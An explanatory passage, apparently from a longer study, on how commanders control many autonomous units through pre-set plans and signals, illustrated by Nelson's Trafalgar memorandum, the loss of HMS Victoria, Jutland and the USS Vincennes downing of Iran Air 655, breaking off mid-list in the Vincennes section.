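# One commander, many autonomous units: control by signals and pre-set plans, and how it fails in fast engagements

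## A commander's signal, a pre-set plan and the human's place in the loop

One commander, called an operator if working at a control station, can direct many ships, missile batteries, drones or ground vehicles at once. Each of these is a unit, meaning that it can carry out an order without anyone steering it. The commander sends a signal, a short message whose full meaning is fixed at both ends before the engagement, to start a pre-set plan. A condition can also start a plan without a signal. For example, a battery might have instructions to fire on anything that comes in above a certain speed.

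Navies used flags to signal pre-set plans, and drone operators now do the same with software. But a ship's captain can see that an order makes no sense and query it or quietly do something else, which software cannot do. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank CNAS, described autonomous systems as brittle. They do exactly what their programmers told them to do, which works well only while the instructions suit the situation.

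### Why the signal is short

Steering even one vehicle takes up most of a person's attention, because the operator must repeatedly check and correct its course. If an operator steers twenty drones in turn, giving each three seconds, every drone flies for 57 seconds between corrections. At 20 metres a second, it covers more than a kilometre in that time. Radio delay makes this worse, because the situation has already changed by the time each correction arrives.

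The solution to signal delay is to run the fast control loop on board. The unit keeps its own course and avoids obstacles, while the person assigns tasks and checks results from time to time. Engineers call this supervisory control. A delayed message then slows the assignment of tasks but doesn't disrupt the steering. The number of units one person can direct this way, called the fan-out, depends largely on how long each unit performs acceptably without attention.

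With pre-set tactics, a commander has to send very little. For example, a mixed force of drones and ground vehicles in a town might have six ready-made tactics, such as surrounding a building or searching it (all the numbers here are illustrative). The town has twenty numbered buildings, and the vehicles form five groups. An order names one tactic, one building and one group, so there are 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 possible orders. Nine bits (binary digits) can distinguish only 512 messages, but ten can distinguish 1,024, so ten are enough for any order. Two letters of ordinary computer text take sixteen. Steering fifty vehicles directly, with sixteen bits of heading and speed for each, ten times a second, would take 8,000 bits every second throughout the operation.

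Ten bits are enough because the signal only selects from plans and information prepared in advance. Everyone already knows where building 14 is and which vehicles make up group 3. The plan for surrounding a building already covers how far apart the vehicles should stand and what the others do if one breaks down. People worked out these details days or months earlier.

The drawback is that the commander can send only orders that planners foresaw. Suppose the commander wants group 3 to surround building 14 but leave the east gate open for people who are fleeing. If no planner thought of that, the order has no number, and the 424 unused codes don't help because the vehicles have no plans attached to them. The commander can send the nearest existing order or explain over a slower channel. Adding a seventh tactic beforehand would not have lengthened the signal, since 700 orders still fit into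 ten bits, but someone would have had to write the plan, test it and make sure that every unit held the same version.

Short codes are also fragile. If orders are sent as the numbers 0 to 599 in binary, flipping one digit at random produces a different valid order about 89% of the time, and the receiving vehicle cannot detect the error. Adding an eleventh digit, chosen so that the number of ones is always even, lets the vehicle detect any single flip and reject the message, but leaves it without an order.

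### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Once units act on their own, the commander's power depends on the point in the sequence at which he or she can intervene. Three terms for this have become standard. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined them for robotic weapons, and Scharre uses them in much the same way.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. Scharre's example is the HARM, a missile that homes in on radars. A person must choose a known or likely radar and authorise each launch. The missile then flies by itself for about four and a half minutes at most, with little ability to look for other targets, so the person approves the target but not every moment of the flight.

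With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual case is a defence against incoming missiles or shells. Once the crew switch it to an automatic mode, it selects and fires at whatever meets its criteria. By 2015, at least thirty countries had defences with such a mode to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that come with very little warning.

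When the human is out of the loop, nobody can step in while the system acts. The Harpy, another anti-radar weapon in Scharre's comparison, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area and dive into a radar it finds. The people who launch it know roughly where enemy radars might be, but they do not choose which one it hits and may be unable to call it back.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test than the image of a loop by asking what would happen without the person. If the system would produce no result, the person is "in the loop". If it would carry on by default, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is "on the loop". They point to an older scale of automation that puts the two at neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human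 objects within a limited time. The difference matters most when the commander is too busy to answer, because the computer then does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

The labels apply to a function, not to a whole machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Nobody supervises that braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a form of control in its own right, provided that the person can review how the system behaved and revise the setting. A commander who relies on a pre-set plan likewise exercises most of the control beforehand.

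A person watching a unit therefore cannot always stop it. To do so, they must see what it is doing, understand that it is wrong and get a message through before it acts. Scharre again uses the example of a car. A steering wheel is useful to an attentive driver in a slow vehicle, but in dense traffic at highway speed, with the driver's mind elsewhere, it gives "merely the illusion of control". Human Rights Watch drew the same distinction when it classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, goes further and argues that such oversight fails under realistic conditions, because decision windows are short and people tend to accept what a machine proposes. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Scharre's slow car is a counterexample. Being in the loop does not guarantee control either,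 if the person approves actions without enough information to judge them.

Being able to stop a system limits the damage it does when it fails. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do, once it fails, before a person can correct it. If a HARM's seeker mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one, the crew can stop launching after the first error. A Harpy with the same fault can search a wide area for hours and find a wrong target, although it can hit only one. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out.

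Officials are considering a move from systems that need human approval before they act to systems that act on their own while a human monitors them and can stop them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes present practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for either approach. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the directive is due for an update.

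### The time arithmetic

Whether a person can really act as gate or switch is often a matter of seconds, and a simple formula gives a first estimate. The time available is the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which anything can still stop it:

time available = (detection range − minimum stopping range) ÷ closing speed

The minimum stopping range exists because a missile destroyed too close still does harm. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, says in Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres.

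Suppose several missiles appear at the same moment, each closing at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner. The defenders see them at 27 km and must stop them before they come within 1.5 km, which leaves 85 seconds. A commander who needs 15 seconds to decide about each missile can decide about five in 75 seconds, but a sixth decision would end at 90 seconds, which is too late. This calculation leaves out the interceptor's flight time and any second shot after a miss. When the commander makes the fifth decision, the fifth missile is 4.5 km away and the interceptor has ten seconds to reach it.

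The time available depends heavily on the missile's speed and the detection range. At 600 metres a second, it falls to 42.5 seconds. If the detection range halves to 13.5 km, as might happen with a missile that flies low behind the horizon, it falls to 40 seconds. Either time is enough for two decisions.

If every shot must pass a gate of human approval, nobody fires at the sixth missile and it gets through. With a switch, the system fires unless someone objects, so it engages the sixth without anyone having looked, which is right only if the target is a missile and not a friendly aircraft. A commander can avoid the queue by making one decision for all six and signalling the start of a plan to fire at everything arriving from that direction. That takes 15 seconds and leaves 70 to spare, but nobody then judges each target individually.

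Real timings are tighter. In early 2024 US destroyers in the Red Sea were shooting down missiles fired from Yemen by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that his crew could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out, and that he had 9 to 15 seconds to choose his action (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The example's 15 seconds is therefore about right for one decision, but two minutes of warning does not allow eight of them. Detecting and tracking the missile, and the interceptor's flight, presumably use up most of the rest, leaving the captain a single short window.

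Sometimes a crew has only seconds to intervene. According to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports a senior defense official's confirmation that the ship used its Phalanx, an automated, radar-guided gun for targets that longer-range missiles have not stopped. Schuster put the missile's speed at about 600 mph and estimated that it was about four seconds from impact when the gun destroyed it. At that speed a missile covers a mile in six seconds, less than half the time of one 15-second decision. Lendon does not report whether a sailor could have held the gun's fire, but doing so would have meant noticing, deciding and acting within those few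 seconds. In practice, the crew had made its decision earlier, by having the gun ready.

### How control breaks

Lack of time is one of six ways in which a commander can lose control of units that are otherwise working:

- There is too little time, and the last moment for stopping a threat passes before the commander has decided.
- A signal goes missing, through smoke, a dead radio or jamming (drowning a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it out), and the unit carries on with whatever it had before.
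- A unit misreads a signal and carries out a different order from the one the commander sent.
- The commander is overloaded, so that some questions go unanswered and others get a yes without any thought.
- The plan no longer fits, and the unit does precisely what its planners wrote in a situation they had not imagined.
- Fast systems react to each other, and the exchange runs its course before anyone has understood it.

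These can occur together. Scharre illustrates this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Automatic safety devices then set off one another, while one valve that should have been open was closed and another had stuck open. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators were present in a control room with some 2,000 alarms and had full authority to intervene. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. They were formally on the loop, but for most of that time they did not know what they needed to stop.

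Units running copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. Scharre observes that this is very unlikely among thousands of people, because they err in different ways. On the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on all eight fighters shut down when they crossed the international date line.

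## Flag signals and battle orders from Trafalgar to Jutland

From the 1790s, a Royal Navy admiral could set several dozen ships moving by hoisting a few coloured flags, because every captain carried the same book of numbered orders. Each captain then handled his own ship. The navy relied on this method for more than a century, and officers, courts and historians have examined its failures in great detail.

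### How the signal book worked

In older fleets, a flag's meaning depended on where it flew. A banner on the flagship's quarter might call the captains to a council, and one at each yardarm might send ships off in chase. Admiral Lord Howe's code of 1790 gave ten flags the values 0 to 9, so that each hoist (a group of flags on one rope) showed the number of an order. Number 16 was "Engage the enemy more closely". The signal book grew from about 260 signals to 340 by 1799, and by 1805 officers had added more than 80 by hand, including number 280, an order to send for fresh beef immediately. To address a single ship, the admiral added two pennants that identified it.

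An admiral using this list could send only the messages its compilers had included. Captain Sir Home Popham partly solved this problem by numbering words. His vocabulary, compiled in 1800 and enlarged in 1803, had nearly 2,000 words and nearly 1,000 ready-made sentences. A red and white flag showed that the numbers came from his book and not the ordinary one. But the code still affected how messages were worded. Before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Vice-Admiral Lord Nelson wanted to signal that England "confides" that every man will do his duty. That word had no number and would have taken eight hoists to spell, so his signal officer suggested "expects", number 269, which took one. "Duty" had no number either, so the signalmen spelled it out in four hoists.

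Popham later made room for far more signals. Ten figure flags in hoists of up to three give at most 999 numbers. With 23 different flags, and none used twice in a hoist, there are 23 single flags, 23 × 22 = 506 pairs and 23 × 22 × 21 = 10,626 triples, for a total of 11,155 signals.

By the age of steam, signalling followed a fixed drill, which Kent describes in *Flag Signalling at Sea*. The flagship hoists the signal. Each other ship raises a striped answering pennant halfway, or "at the dip", to show that it has seen the flags. When its officers have looked up the meaning and are ready to act, they raise the pennant to the top, or "close up". Ships in the middle of a long line repeat the whole hoist so that ships farther along can read it. Once every pennant is close up, the admiral hauls the flags down, which is the signal to move.

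The drill lets the admiral see who has not yet understood, and it lets all the ships start a manoeuvre together, which matters when they are steaming a few hundred yards apart. But the order takes effect only when the signal comes down, so one slow ship holds up the rest. Small errors also change a signal's meaning. In the modern code that Kent uses for his examples, the TURN pennant above a 9 means turn 90 degrees to starboard, and the 9 above the pennant means turn 90 degrees to port.

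Repeating ships could carry a signal a long way. Two days before Trafalgar, Captain Blackwood of the frigate Euryalus wrote to his wife that he was within four miles of the enemy and "talking to Lord Nelson" through a chain of frigates, though Nelson's fleet was sixteen leagues (about 48 sea miles) away. An enemy who obtained the code could also send false signals. The French captured a schooner whose commander had an unauthorised copy of the signal book, then used the schooner to signal one of Nelson's scouts to anchor off Toulon. The scout's captain was not deceived, and Nelson changed the numbers that the flags stood for.

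### Nelson's memorandum

On 9 October 1805, twelve days before Trafalgar, Nelson sent his captains a plan for a fleet of forty ships. The full text is in Nelson, *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*. He thought that forming forty ships into a single line of battle in variable winds and thick weather would take so long that the enemy would probably get away. The fleet would therefore sail in the formation it would fight in, with two lines of sixteen ships and a separate squadron of the eight fastest.

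Nelson's second in command, Vice-Admiral Collingwood, would break through the enemy's line at about the twelfth ship from the rear. Nelson would break through near the centre, and the fast squadron would do so a little ahead of the centre, to make sure of catching the enemy's commander. This would leave about twenty enemy ships untouched at the front, but Nelson expected to win before they could turn back to help.

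The memorandum then covers what to do when signals fail. Once Collingwood knew the intention, he had entire control of his own line. Captains were to treat their line as their rallying point. If signals were hidden or unclear, a captain who laid his ship next to an enemy's could not "do very wrong". A captain could follow this default rule in smoke without further orders, and it would bring him into the close fighting that the plan depended on.

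Nelson told Collingwood in a covering letter that he was only guessing at where they would find the enemy, and that he wanted to give "full scope to your judgment". He had written the memorandum for a battle against 46 enemy ships, but on 21 October he had 27 ships against 33 and formed no separate squadron. He still attacked in two columns and won. The plan worked despite the change because it set out what captains should achieve, and Nelson had discussed his ideas with them for months. After his victory at the Nile in 1798, he had written to Howe that fighting at night had been to his advantage because each captain knew his duty.

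### Tryon and the loss of the Victoria

Steam engines let ships keep exact formation, and signal books grew thicker over the nineteenth century as they added drills for doing so. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, who commanded the Mediterranean Fleet in the early 1890s, doubted that any of this would work in battle. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* lists the practical objections to flag signals: masts hide the flags, they look smaller at a distance, and a ship directly upwind or downwind sees them edge-on.

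Tryon's alternative took its name, TA, from the short signal that started it. According to Hansard, an Admiralty spokesman told Parliament in August 1893 that the system elaborated a signal long in the signal book, and that ships manoeuvred without signals by closely watching and following the admiral's motions. The Channel Squadron had tried it and reported favourably on the whole, with several minor alterations. The National Maritime Museum's *Notes on the TA system of signalling, 1892* records printed memoranda on fleet manoeuvres that Tryon issued from his flagship, HMS Victoria, in October 1891 and September 1892.

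On 22 June 1893 Tryon's fleet was steaming off the coast of what is now Lebanon in two columns, 6 cables (1,200 yards) apart. He wanted to reverse course by wheeling each column inwards, towards the other. Kent gives the turning circles as about 4 cables across, so the two turns needed about 8 cables, or 10 with a safe gap of 2 cables afterwards. Tryon's staff raised the problem, and he told them to leave the distance at 6 cables.

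The Victoria hoisted two signals, one for each column. The other ships raised their answering pennants halfway while their officers checked the meaning. One after another, they raised the pennants fully, assuming that Tryon had a clever manoeuvre in mind. Only the Camperdown, leading the other column under Rear-Admiral Markham, still hesitated. Tryon hoisted the Camperdown's identification pennants, a standard public rebuke, and asked by semaphore what Markham was waiting for. Markham gave way and the signal flags came down. The two leading ships turned towards each other, and the Camperdown rammed the Victoria, which sank within about fifteen minutes, killing 358 men, including Tryon.

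The fatal order was an ordinary one from the signal book, and every ship had acknowledged it. The collision therefore did not result from TA, which did without signals, though many thought it discredited Tryon's whole approach. The signalling drill had even worked to the extent that Markham's pennant showed Tryon that a subordinate had doubts.

The most likely cause is an arithmetic mistake. According to The National Interest, the court-martial's best guess was that Tryon had confused the radius of the turn with its diameter. If each column had needed only 2 cables to turn, two turns plus a gap of 2 would have added up to the 6 cables he ordered, though nobody knows what he was thinking.

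Tryon's reputation also contributed to the disaster. The United Press Association's *The Naval Disaster* reported that Markham told the court he had expected Tryon to circle round outside the Camperdown. Under questioning he admitted that he had never seen such a manoeuvre, and another admiral testified that the signal book allowed only one interpretation. A later dispatch under the same title gave the view of Captain Noel of the Temeraire that Tryon's manoeuvres were often obscure but never dangerous. Noel had asked the flagship to repeat the signal and had hoped to the last that Markham would disobey. The best argument against Tryon's method is that it had taught his officers to expect surprises and trust that they would turn out well. The Spectator's *Life of Sir George Tryon*, an 1897 review of a biography, likewise concluded that the trust he inspired helped turn one blunder into certain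 disaster.

But Tryon had also told them when to disobey. The Spectator reported in July 1893 that the court had seen a memorandum he wrote that May, which said that orders to move ships were always subject to due regard for their safety. If literal obedience would cause a collision, captains were to avoid the danger and still achieve the object of the order if they could. Markham had this rule but did not use it. The court blamed the turning signal and acquitted the survivors. The Otago Witness' *The Victoria Disaster* found that the press broadly agreed but regretted that Markham had not dared to disobey.

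TA lost its chief advocate, but officers were still passing around a booklet on the system in 1900 (it appears in the National Maritime Museum's *Printed notes on fleet manoeuvres and the TA system of signalling*). By 1914, however, the navy had gone back to detailed orders and close control.

### Jutland: the missed turn

On 31 May 1916, 151 British warships met 99 German ones off the coast of Denmark, according to the historian John Brooks. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe commanded the British Grand Fleet, with Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty's Battle Cruiser Fleet scouting to the south. Jellicoe had prepared his subordinates with the Grand Fleet Battle Orders, standing instructions that fill several volumes in the archives. Yates (1998), in *The Jutland controversy*, judges that fleet orders left very little room for individual action.

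One part of the plan was more flexible. Corbett, in *Naval Operations, Volume 3, Spring 1915 to June 1916*, the official history, explains that Jellicoe meant to keep the four fast battleships of the 5th Battle Squadron outside the main line, free to attack part of the enemy fleet when a chance came. But three of Beatty's battle cruisers had gone north for gunnery practice, and the squadron, under Rear-Admiral Evan-Thomas, had temporarily taken their place. It was therefore with Beatty, who had his own way of working.

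Beatty's captains knew to take their lead from his flagship's movements. Evan-Thomas did not, because nobody had given him the Battle Cruiser Fleet's standing orders. Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland*, which draws on Andrew Gordon's book *The Rules of the Game*, adds that the two admirals apparently never met during the eight days they spent in the same harbour.

At 2.15 p.m. Beatty's force turned north to join Jellicoe. Five minutes later the light cruiser Galatea signalled that the enemy was in sight to the east. At 2.25 Beatty ordered his destroyers by flag to prepare for a course to the south-south-east. A searchlight repeated this message to Evan-Thomas's flagship, the Barham, at 2.30, but Corbett could not establish whether anyone passed it to the admiral on the bridge. At 2.32 Beatty hoisted the order for the whole force to turn.

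The 5th Battle Squadron was about five miles away and could not read the flags. The battle cruiser Tiger was supposed to relay Beatty's signals by searchlight, but it was no longer the nearest ship to the squadron, as it had been before the turn north, and it did not pass on the order. Evan-Thomas kept to his last order. According to Wavell Room, he took Beatty's turn for another zigzag against submarines, although his flag captain and other staff officers urged him to follow. He turned at 2.40.

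Eight minutes made a large difference because the two groups were steaming in nearly opposite directions. At about 19 knots each, they widened the distance between them from five sea miles to roughly ten. This agrees with Corbett, who puts the gap at over ten miles. Wavell Room gives almost fifteen, which seems too large for an eight-minute delay.

By half past three Evan-Thomas had cut a corner and closed to six miles, but he was still too far behind when the battle cruisers opened fire. Beatty fought the first phase with six ships against five German ones, when he could have had ten. Brooks counts 6 British hits in that phase against at least 22 German ones. The battle cruiser Indefatigable blew up, and the Queen Mary followed soon afterwards. When the 5th Battle Squadron came into range, it probably scored about seven hits to the battle cruisers' three over the same period. Brooks thinks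 both lost ships would most probably have survived if all ten British ships had fought together from the start.

### The late turn north

Beatty then sighted the main German fleet under Vice-Admiral Scheer coming from the south. He turned his battle cruisers round to lead the Germans towards Jellicoe. The 5th Battle Squadron passed him still heading south, and his order for it to turn came late.

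Under the flag drill, a squadron holds its course until the flagship hauls the signal down, so any delay in hoisting, reading or hauling down carries it further along the old course. If the squadron was making the 25 knots Beatty had ordered earlier and the Germans were making 16, the two sides closed by about two-thirds of a sea mile each minute.

The order was also for a turn in succession, so the four ships turned one after another at the same spot, where German gunners could aim. Turning together would have let them all start back at once. Two of the ships suffered serious damage. Evan-Thomas could see the German battleships, but he carried out the order as given.

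### Jellicoe's deployment

Jellicoe was approaching from the north with 24 battleships in six columns. Before fighting, he had to spread them into a single line across the enemy's path ("crossing the T"), so that most of his guns could bear while the leading German ships blocked the fire of those behind them. He needed to know where the enemy was to choose which way to form the line.

At Jutland, Jellicoe received very little useful information about the German fleet's position. The Battle of Jutland Centenary Initiative's *British Battlefield Intelligence* counts five reports of it between 4.38 and 5 p.m. Three came from Commodore Goodenough and gave different positions, and a signal from Beatty arrived scrambled. The British flagships had also miscalculated their own positions, Jellicoe's by four miles and Beatty's by seven, so even an accurate report of the enemy's bearing could mislead.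 At 6.01 Jellicoe asked Beatty for news, and Beatty replied with the direction of the German battle cruisers only. He gave a bearing for the battle fleet at 6.14.

Jellicoe decided within about two minutes, and at 6.15 he hoisted three flags, then known as "Equal Speed Charlie London". The column on the left led off and the others followed it into line. He had judged correctly, and the German fleet came out of the mist heading for the middle of his line. Three flags could move 24 battleships because their captains already knew how to form the line and needed only to be told the direction.

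He could hardly have sent anything more elaborate. The Battle of Jutland Centenary Initiative's *Signaling* estimates that passing a flag message along all 29 British capital ships, a line almost eight miles long, could take up to half an hour. Large ships could see each other at about 14 miles, and the fleets were approaching at a combined 50 knots, so they would meet about 17 minutes after sighting. Wireless orders could also be delayed or lost. The Germans could jam them, shellfire could bring down the aerials, and the NSA's *Jutland Memoir* describes a laborious routine in which the wireless office decoded each order and sent it back to the signal officer for checking before transmission.

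Jellicoe then lost contact with the enemy twice. Scheer turned his whole line about and disappeared into the mist, blundered back into the British line, and escaped again while his destroyers attacked. Jellicoe turned his battleships away because he feared torpedoes. During the night the Germans crossed behind him and got home.

### Obedience or bad decisions

Gordon's *The Rules of the Game* traces the British failures to a culture of obedience that developed during the long peace after Trafalgar. As The National Interest summarises the book, the habit that stopped Markham from refusing a fatal order in 1893 also dulled initiative in 1916. Yates gives two examples from a German raid on the Yorkshire coast in December 1914. Beatty signalled a recall to some of his light cruisers. He did not intend it for Goodenough, who was in contact with the enemy, but Goodenough obeyed it and lost the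 Germans. Soon afterwards Rear-Admiral Arbuthnot had them in sight, but would not let his flag captain fire without a signal from his superior.

On the night after Jutland, several British captains saw large German ships slip past and neither fired nor reported them. The captain of the Thunderer later explained that he had thought it unwise to reveal the fleet's position unless an attack was obvious. Jellicoe's flagship sent 42 wireless and 85 lamp signals between 9.17 p.m. and 2.20 a.m. but received very little information in return.

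Brooks attributes more of the result to particular decisions and technical conditions. In his account, Beatty made an elementary mistake by not engaging with his whole force. He also approached at too steep an angle, so when the Germans opened fire, his ships were still manoeuvring clear of smoke and some of their guns could not yet bear. The British ships' ranges were mostly wrong, and they left one German ship without an opponent. British propellant was also more likely than German propellant to turn a fire into a magazine explosion. The publisher describes his book-length study, Brooks (2016), as a reassessment of how far technology, as well as tactics and leadership, influenced the outcome.

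Gordon's explanation, obedience, fits the eight minutes before 2.40 well, because Evan-Thomas waited even though his staff could see what was happening. But the flags were unreadable at that distance, so someone also failed to get the message through. Obedience explains much less about the next fifty minutes, when Beatty knew heavy enemy ships were near and did nothing to gather his force.

Encouraging initiative was not enough either. Yates describes Beatty as the most prominent senior officer to encourage freedom of action, yet both of the 5th Battle Squadron's signal failures happened under his command. During the night Captain Farie suddenly turned his destroyer flotilla away from the enemy, which Brooks argues broke up the best chance of a massed torpedo attack. Nelson's captains could act without signals because they knew what he was trying to do, whereas Evan-Thomas had to guess Beatty's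 intentions.

The Strategist's *Beating away from the lee shore of Jutland (part 1)* (2016) describes how the navy came to understand better after Jutland that squadron commanders needed authority to respond to events on their own. The fleet drilled night-fighting procedures that everyone understood and would start without waiting for an order. By 1918, reviews of major exercises listed every report of the enemy that ships had sent and every one they should have sent but had not. Jellicoe warned his captains never to assume that the commander-in-chief saw what they saw.

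Within each squadron, however, ships manoeuvred together even more tightly than before, because gunnery officers wanted two to four ships to concentrate their fire as a single unit.

For eight minutes Evan-Thomas behaved much like a drone programmed to continue with its last order when it loses contact with its commander. But people on his bridge had seen the battle cruisers turn and understood why, and in the end he turned too. A drone has only what its designers built into it. That is sometimes better than a captain's judgement, since a simple check that compared 6 cables with 8 would have rejected Tryon's order however angry he became, though someone would have had to think of writing it. Nelson could put his rule for lost signals into one sentence because his captains could tell an enemy from a friend and would notice if the rule had stopped making sense. Anyone who gives the same rule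 to a machine has to define an enemy ship in advance, along with every circumstance in which the machine should hold back.

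## Missile defence on standing rules with a human veto, 1980s to 2003

Nelson could let his captains act on what they saw, but by the 1980s the US Navy had to write such decisions down in advance. Jets and missiles could reach a ship within minutes of appearing on radar, too soon for a commander to signal what to do about each one. Officers therefore entered standing rules into a computer beforehand. If a track (a moving object that the radar is following) met certain criteria, the computer would warn the crew, recommend a shot or fire. The commander wrote the rules and tried to stop any wrong action they triggered.

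The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are the best-documented systems of this kind, and both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat, for almost opposite reasons. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had the right information in their computer in 1988 but acted on something else. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews accepted their computer's errors.

### The rules on an Aegis ship

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Crews run it from the combat information centre and can choose how much it does by itself. In the most manual setting, a sailor picks a target and orders each step of the attack. In the semi-automatic settings, the computers work out the shot, but somebody must order it. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the standing rules unless somebody stops it.

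Most standing rules handle lesser tasks than firing, such as querying a track or alerting an operator. The *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Department of Defense's official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the Vincennes's rules for 3 July 1988. Under one rule, the system sent an identification query to nearby tracks once a minute. Another alerted an operator to inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 nautical miles away, and again between 15 and 30. A boat 15 to 25 miles away triggered an alert only if its course would bring it within 4 miles of the ship.

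One rule labelled an unidentified aircraft an "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away and flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which no ordinary airliner could do.

The system could not launch its long-range missiles without a human decision that day. Under Captain Will Rogers's standing orders, only he and his tactical action officer could release weapons, and someone had to turn a key to launch a missile. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on.

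He also relied on command by negation, a long-standing naval practice that resembles a veto over a machine. A subordinate acts on his own judgement and reports what he is doing, and the commander speaks only to forbid it. This saves time and lets one commander follow several fights at once. But a commander who hears only reports can veto a mistaken action only if the reports show that it is wrong.

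Rogers had seated his best air-warfare officer beside him to watch the sky and advise him. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that command by negation made Rogers depend even more on what this officer told him.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The year before, Iraq had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy had since told its captains they did not have to wait to be fired on. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

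Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas during the gunfight. It was almost half an hour late, and its normal route led towards the ship. Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes, logs and testimony, in Greenwich time:

- **06:47.** The radar picked up the airliner 47 miles away. A sailor labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" once it was over water.
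- **06:49.** The ship began sending radio warnings, at 40 miles.
- **06:50.** The identification supervisor reported a code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and word spread through the room.
- **06:51.** At 28 miles, the ship told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether he agreed. He did, but told the crew to warn it first.
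- **06:52.** The aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it.
- **06:53.** With the aircraft inside 15 miles, an operator began calling out that it was descending.
- **06:54.** Rogers turned the key at five seconds past the minute. The first missile left 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 miles from the ship. Everyone on board died.

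Fogarty put the time between Rogers hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire at about three minutes and 40 seconds. Crist thought Rogers's real window for the decision was less than a minute. At 380 knots the airliner covered a mile every nine and a half seconds, and the ship's missiles were less effective against targets inside 10 miles.

Rogers was also dealing with a jammed gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, which threw books and equipment to the floor. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west seemed positioned to guide an attack. Rogers considered the small boats the most immediate threat and kept his own display on them.

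The task force commander's approval added little protection. He had no usable live data link, so he was judging the crew's description of the aircraft and could not check it.

The tapes show that this description was wrong in almost every respect:

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, "F-14" |
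| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, later given as 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off course and moving into an attack position |

The crew had the correct altitude available for most of the engagement. In their radio warnings, sailors gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

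### Why the crew and the tapes disagreed

The false F-14 identification came from equipment whose distance setting had to be moved by hand. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, while any aircraft can use Mode III. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, presumably thinking that the replies he saw came from it. But the device accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not move with the selected track, so it was still set to the airport after the airliner had left.

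Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals much farther than normal. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system, which tied each reply to a track, never recorded Mode II for Flight 655.

The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, was responsible for keeping the captain informed of the tactical picture, and his console showed the aircraft climbing. He thought the gunboats were distracting everyone and used every gap on the internal circuit to report on the aircraft, shouting by the end.

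Fogarty suggested that the operator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude, or that he might have mistaken one number for the other. Navy medical specialists offered a broader explanation, scenario fulfilment, in which he unconsciously made new data fit once he was sure that the aircraft was an attacking F-14. Three other people in the room also remembered a descent, though their memories may not have been independent.

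Witnesses probably misremembered the figures afterwards too. The air controller supervisor recalled that the airliner was at 7,800 feet when it was 6 miles away. According to the tapes, it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Several people could have caught the errors:

- The air-warfare officer had a console directly in front of him that showed the altitude. He passed on the reports without looking, and told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt them".
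- An officer behind him watched the aircraft climb, jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this but heard nothing more to support it.
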